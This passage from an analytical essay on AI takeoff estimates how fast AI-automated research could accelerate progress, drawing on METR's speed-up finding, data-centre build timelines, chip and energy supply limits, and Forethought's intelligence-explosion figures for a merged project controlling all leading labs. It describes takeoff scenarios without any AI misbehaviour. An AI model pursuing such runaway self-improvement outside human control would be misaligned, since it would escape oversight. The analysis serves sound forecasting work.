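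METR's finding is weak evidence for or against such a cap. With equal weight on labour and compute and a tenfold gain in labour, the previous section's formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.4 if ρ is −1, 1.9 if ρ is −0.2 and 2.1 if ρ is 0. All three are within METR's range of uncertainty. But with unlimited labour, overall progress would be at most 1.5 times the old pace if ρ is −1 and about 16 times if ρ is −0.2. It would have no limit if ρ is 0, so only then could it reach 25 times the old pace.

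The central estimate of 1.7 counts against the lowest cap of 1.5. Even that conclusion assumes that Anthropic had no unusual increase in compute for experiments, which Tadepalli disputes.

Extending the trend doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on which measure is extended. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026. The speed-up then rose to 1.7-fold in six months, so the gain over the old pace grew 3.5-fold, from 0.2 to 0.7. If the gain keeps growing at that rate, the speed-up reaches 25-fold in spring 2028. But the speed-up itself grew only 1.4-fold, and extending that growth leads to 25-fold in autumn 2030. Neither calculation includes a cap or a minimum generation time.

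Ord cautions that measurements over a short period can't show whether growth will run away, because that depends on what happens later. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the pattern would look explosive, but continuing it would never lead to infinite growth. Growth can also look different depending on the scale. A chess program's rating may rise by the same number of points each year while its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply. Anthropic's index has a similar ambiguity, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points per year, not necessarily twice as much of anything more basic.

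METR's study is still the best evidence that the feedback loop has begun to work inside a leading company. It makes a further speed-up of two or three times easy to believe, because Anthropic has already achieved something similar and AI still does only part of the research. A 25-fold speed-up of overall progress would require the same relationship to hold across a range of labour hundreds of times wider than anyone has observed. Anthropic also achieved its speed-up while its main rivals remained independent, so the finding doesn't directly support the idea that absorbing them sets off a takeoff.

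Two measurements would narrow the range of possible outcomes. Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. If those times fell from months to weeks as AI took over more of the work, the case for a very fast takeoff would be much stronger. Tadepalli would most like to know how quickly the leading models are becoming more efficient. An explosion occurs in 85% of his simulations in the top fifth for speed of efficiency gains, and in none of those in the bottom fifth.

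## Energy, chip supply and the physical limits of computing

Once a merged project is using all its rivals' chips, it needs better software or new hardware to speed up further. New hardware takes time because companies have to make the chips, build data centres for them and find the power to run them. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, one of the largest AI data centres of 2026, shows how long the last two steps take.

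### Twenty-nine months in Abilene

The infrastructure company Crusoe is developing the Stargate Abilene site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks the site's progress from satellite images, permits and company statements. The site has computing power equivalent to 1.02 million H100s and cost about $31.2 billion. Its computers can draw 824 megawatts, about as much as San Diego uses on average, and cooling and other equipment bring the planned total to 1,200 megawatts.

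| Date | Progress | H100 equivalents running |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| June 2025 | Oracle delivers the first racks | 0 |
| September 2025 | Building 1 starts running | 127,000 |
| December 2025 | Building 2 | 255,000 |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 (estimate) | 509,000 |
| September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 | 764,000 |
| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 (estimate) | 1,019,000 |

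The first building took 16 months and all eight took 29. Crusoe (2025) had expected to finish in mid-2026. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November 2026 after reviewing their progress. In the same update, it also moved back its dates for Buildings 3 and 4, because a post by Oracle implied that only the first two buildings were running.

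These records show that finished walls and roofs were not enough for a building to start running. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above in March, about two months before they started running. In late July the last four buildings had roofs, but workers were still fitting them out. The records don't include a reason for the delay, but power may also have contributed. The first two buildings could run from a 200-megawatt substation already on the site, while the full campus needed a much larger one that was still unfinished in January.

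Reports disagree about why OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand the site further. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* cites power, since the extra supply was at least a year away. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* cites financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its needs. Oracle called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect", according to 3DTested's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*.

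The Decoder adds that OpenAI wanted to put Nvidia's next generation of chips in a different data centre, which makes sense if power is scarce. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a site 20 kilometres from Abilene that should eventually run the equivalent of 3.6 million H100s on 1,400 megawatts. It would do about twice as much computing per watt as Abilene, at about half the cost per H100 equivalent. The site would have more than half the compute that the five leading laboratories used in total at the end of 2025.

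### How much faster builders can go

SpaceXAI built its Colossus 2 site in Memphis much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the company began clearing land in February 2025 and had 239 megawatts running less than eight months later, in October, while Abilene took almost 19 months to reach 206 megawatts. Colossus 2 passed 900 megawatts in June 2026, and Epoch AI now ranks it the world's largest AI data centre, with 1,246 megawatts and the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s.

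xAI saved time by starting next to an existing building and by generating its own power. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* explains that the company acquired a former power plant across the state border in Mississippi, where regulators soon gave it temporary approval to run gas turbines. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article based on local permits, reports that xAI had earlier built its own substations for $24 million each. It puts the construction time at 97 days, compared with the 12 to 18 months the local utility would have taken.

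So a company run by people cut the usual build time by more than half, which suggests that much of that time is spent on queues, permits and coordination. An AI that planned better could probably save some of it at other sites, and so could a government that waived the rules. Slower sites have more room to improve. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in Indiana, for example, took 32 months to reach 1,037 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects that the next 14 buildings will take 22 months from early foundations to operation.

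Generating power on site doesn't always avoid delays. Oracle plans to run a large site in New Mexico on fuel cells and promises the first delivery to the customer there in the first half of 2027 (*From the Q4 Earnings Call*). SemiAnalysis estimates that gas supply problems could delay the project by a year or two, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). In Texas, a freeze on state permits may push the final investment decision on a gas-powered site for Microsoft into 2027, according to Stan's *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* (2026).

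Some of the work has to happen on site, however good the planning is. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and a running data centre, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Abilene's first building took 16 months. If perfect planning eliminated the first 11, the remaining five would limit the speed-up to about a factor of three.

### From chip factory to power socket

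A data centre also needs chips, which are made in factories that take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI processors, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. The cleanrooms must keep out almost all dust, and engineers have to install and tune the machines before the factory can produce reliable chips.

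The hardest machines to get are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography systems, which use light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it sells a few dozen a year. Its suppliers would have to expand before it could make many more, because each machine contains specialised lasers and mirrors that few companies can produce.

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* predicts that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028, partly because there won't be enough EUV machines. A commenter objected that the immediate shortage is in cleanroom space at TSMC, which the company can foresee and correct in time for 2028, and that new chips will still be faster. The author replied that transistors no longer shrink much and that each new generation of chips needs more passes through EUV machines, so the supply of these machines sets the limit. Shackelford expects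 compute per watt to double, which supports the commenter in the short term but doesn't remove the limit on the number of machines.

Each AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking thin memory chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. They can switch some production over from ordinary memory, but a large increase needs new factories, which again take years to build. Specialised plants then package the processor and its memory by mounting them side by side on a base with very fine wiring. A shortage of packaging capacity can leave finished processors unusable.

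The last step is connecting the data centre to the grid. Utilities may have to add power plants, lines and substations for one customer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that planning is harder because some developers request power for "phantom data centers" they have no firm plans to build.

| Step | Recent or typical time | What faster thinking could shorten | What still takes time |
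|---|---|---|---|
| New chip factory | 3 to 4 years | Design and planning | Construction, tuning the machines |
| New chip design in an existing factory | Many months | Design and simulation | Hundreds of processing steps per wafer |
| Substation | 3 to 18 months | Queues and paperwork | Making and installing transformers |
| Data centre of about a gigawatt | 15 to 32 months | Permits, orders and schedules | Building, wiring and cooling |
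| Fitting out a finished building | About 5 months | Finding faults | Installing racks and cables |

AI could also speed up the physical work without robots. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI could direct manual workers well enough to make them at least as productive as today's best workers. This requires only better thinking, so it could start early. The gain would be moderate, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work, and it would do little to shorten the months a wafer spends in a factory.

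Despite these delays, compute has grown quickly because companies started many projects years ago and now finish some every month. The most compute at any one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A merged project would inherit its rivals' orders and half-built sites, and it would no longer bid against them for scarce chips. But the merger wouldn't add any lithography machines, so total chip supply over the next year or two would stay close to what manufacturers had already planned.

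### The least energy a calculation can use

Physics sets a much more distant limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information must release heat. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it means resetting it to 0 whichever it was. Two possible states become one, so disorder inside the memory falls, and the surroundings have to gain at least as much disorder in the form of heat. The minimum energy is

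E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, E is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^-13 joules. Abilene's computers can perform 2.02 × 10^21 simpler 8-bit operations a second on 824 megawatts, or 4 × 10^-13 joules per operation. The Abilene figure is about 140 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit.

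That comparison overstates the room for improvement because each operation erases many bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) considers an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one. Sixteen bits go in and eight come out, so the chip erases at least eight, plus a few more during the calculation. Forethought rounds this up to ten, which reduces the gap for Abilene to a factor of about 14 million. Forethought's own estimate of the gap is about 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, because it starts from chips four times as efficient.

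Conventional circuits can't come close to erasing as few as ten bits per multiplication, because each multiplication takes hundreds of small switches, most of which erase information. Each switch also has to use far more than the minimum energy, or random heat would cause errors. Moving data along the wires uses even more energy.

In a 2023 paper, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated that chips using the type of transistor in all of today's AI chips could become roughly 200 times more efficient. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leakage. Forethought uses the same figure for improvements within current technology. A 200-fold gain would let Abilene use the same power to do the work of about 200 million H100s, or 12 times the work of all the AI chips running in the world at the end of 2025.

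Going further would take a different kind of computer. *Reversible computing* avoids erasing information by keeping enough of it to run each step backwards, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply. But reversible circuits generally save energy by switching slowly, so they would be better suited to running a huge number of slow copies of an AI system than a single very fast copy.

#### Energy for one fast copy

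Even with today's chips, energy doesn't prevent an AI from thinking much faster. Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model needs about 20 trillion operations per token, which would take about 8 joules at Abilene's peak efficiency. One copy running at 1,000 times human speed, as AI 2027 measures it, would produce 13,300 tokens a second and use about 110 kilowatts, roughly as much as one modern rack. Abilene has enough power for about 7,600 such copies.

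In practice the copies would need more power, because chips that serve one fast line of thought spend much of their time waiting for data. At a tenth of peak efficiency, Abilene could still power 760 copies. Memory and connections are too slow for anyone to run a model this large at such a speed, as the hardware figures for 2026 showed.

At the ten-bit version of Landauer's limit, a copy could run on about 8 watts while thinking a million times faster than a person. At that speed, it would have only 0.3 nanoseconds for each of its 250 layers. Light travels 9 centimetres in that time, so the distance signals must travel would become a problem long before energy did.

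### How far progress could go in total

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how much further software, chip technology and chip production could improve. It measures all three in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra chips. AI could improve each one and use the gains to improve it again, but the delays differ greatly among the three.

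| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% | 12 or 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to make new chips | About 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | 5, or 14 with solar power from space |

The percentages apply to each process separately after full automation, and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. Forethought's summary gives 13 orders of magnitude for software, while its detailed calculation gives 12. The total on Earth is about 23 orders of magnitude. For comparison, the 2.5-fold increase from the merger in AI 2027 is 0.4 of an order of magnitude.

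The chip production figure starts from an estimate that AI uses 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. Forethought assumes that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar panels on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by 3,000, which gives a factor of 300,000. The share has already grown. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts and typically use 60–80% of it, or about 0.4% of the world's electricity. Producing 3,000 times today's energy would require collecting a large part of the sunlight that reaches the ground, which makes it a physical ceiling that no company could plan to reach.

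#### The software estimate

The software figure is the most important for a sudden takeoff, because software has the shortest delay, but it is the least certain. Forethought estimates that a human uses about 10^24 operations to learn over a lifetime, and assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10^29. If each of those operations is about as useful as one in the brain, as Forethought also assumes, matching human efficiency would be worth five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another four to ten for improving on the brain, which spends little time on focused study, learns from poor data and has to meet biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

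Forethought's assumption about how much computation GPT-6 would use now looks too high. GPT-6 models came out in 2026, but all of Abilene's chips running perfectly for 100 days would perform only 1.7 × 10^28 operations, a sixth of the assumed total. If GPT-6 used a tenth of that total, the gap between AI and human learning is four orders of magnitude instead of five, which is a small change to an estimate with a range of six orders of magnitude.

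In a podcast discussion with Davidson for Forethought, James Tillman questioned an estimate of how far AI could surpass the brain. The estimate was based on Chinchilla scaling, the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but only about a billion seconds of experience by the age of 30. By this rule, it is far too large for the amount of experience it gets, and the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

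That is a good reason to distrust the estimate. Researchers derived the rule from language models, and it may fail for a learner this small that trains for this long. A honeybee-sized brain might never hold what an educated person knows, however long it studied. Tillman's doubt shows that this way of calculating the margin is weak, but not that AI can't surpass the brain's efficiency.

Past progress also gives little support for a gain as large as 10^12 on fixed hardware. Tillman's earlier notes for Forethought cite an estimate that algorithms became only 155 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 for training runs of a fixed small size. Automated researchers could work much faster than people did, but they would have to go far beyond any improvement observed so far.

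#### How fast, and who controls it

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Forethought thinks it could conceivably double every day at most, about 100 times the recent rate, because developers can test some improvements to existing models within a day and fruit flies, which contain small biological computers, can double in number within days. The fruit fly comparison is weak, since a fly's brain can't run other software and no factory can copy itself as a fly does. The argument from quick testing is more plausible, but Forethought, like Ord, expects such quick improvements to run out.

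In one of Forethought's scenarios, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold without new hardware, then slows down until better chips and more factories arrive. The merger would matter most during the rapid phase, because whoever owns the most existing chips and the best algorithms could improve fastest.

A project that took over every leading AI laboratory would still need lithography machines from the Netherlands, chip factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and gas or grid power from local suppliers. For its first year or two, it would have to do most of its computing on chips that already existed or were on order.
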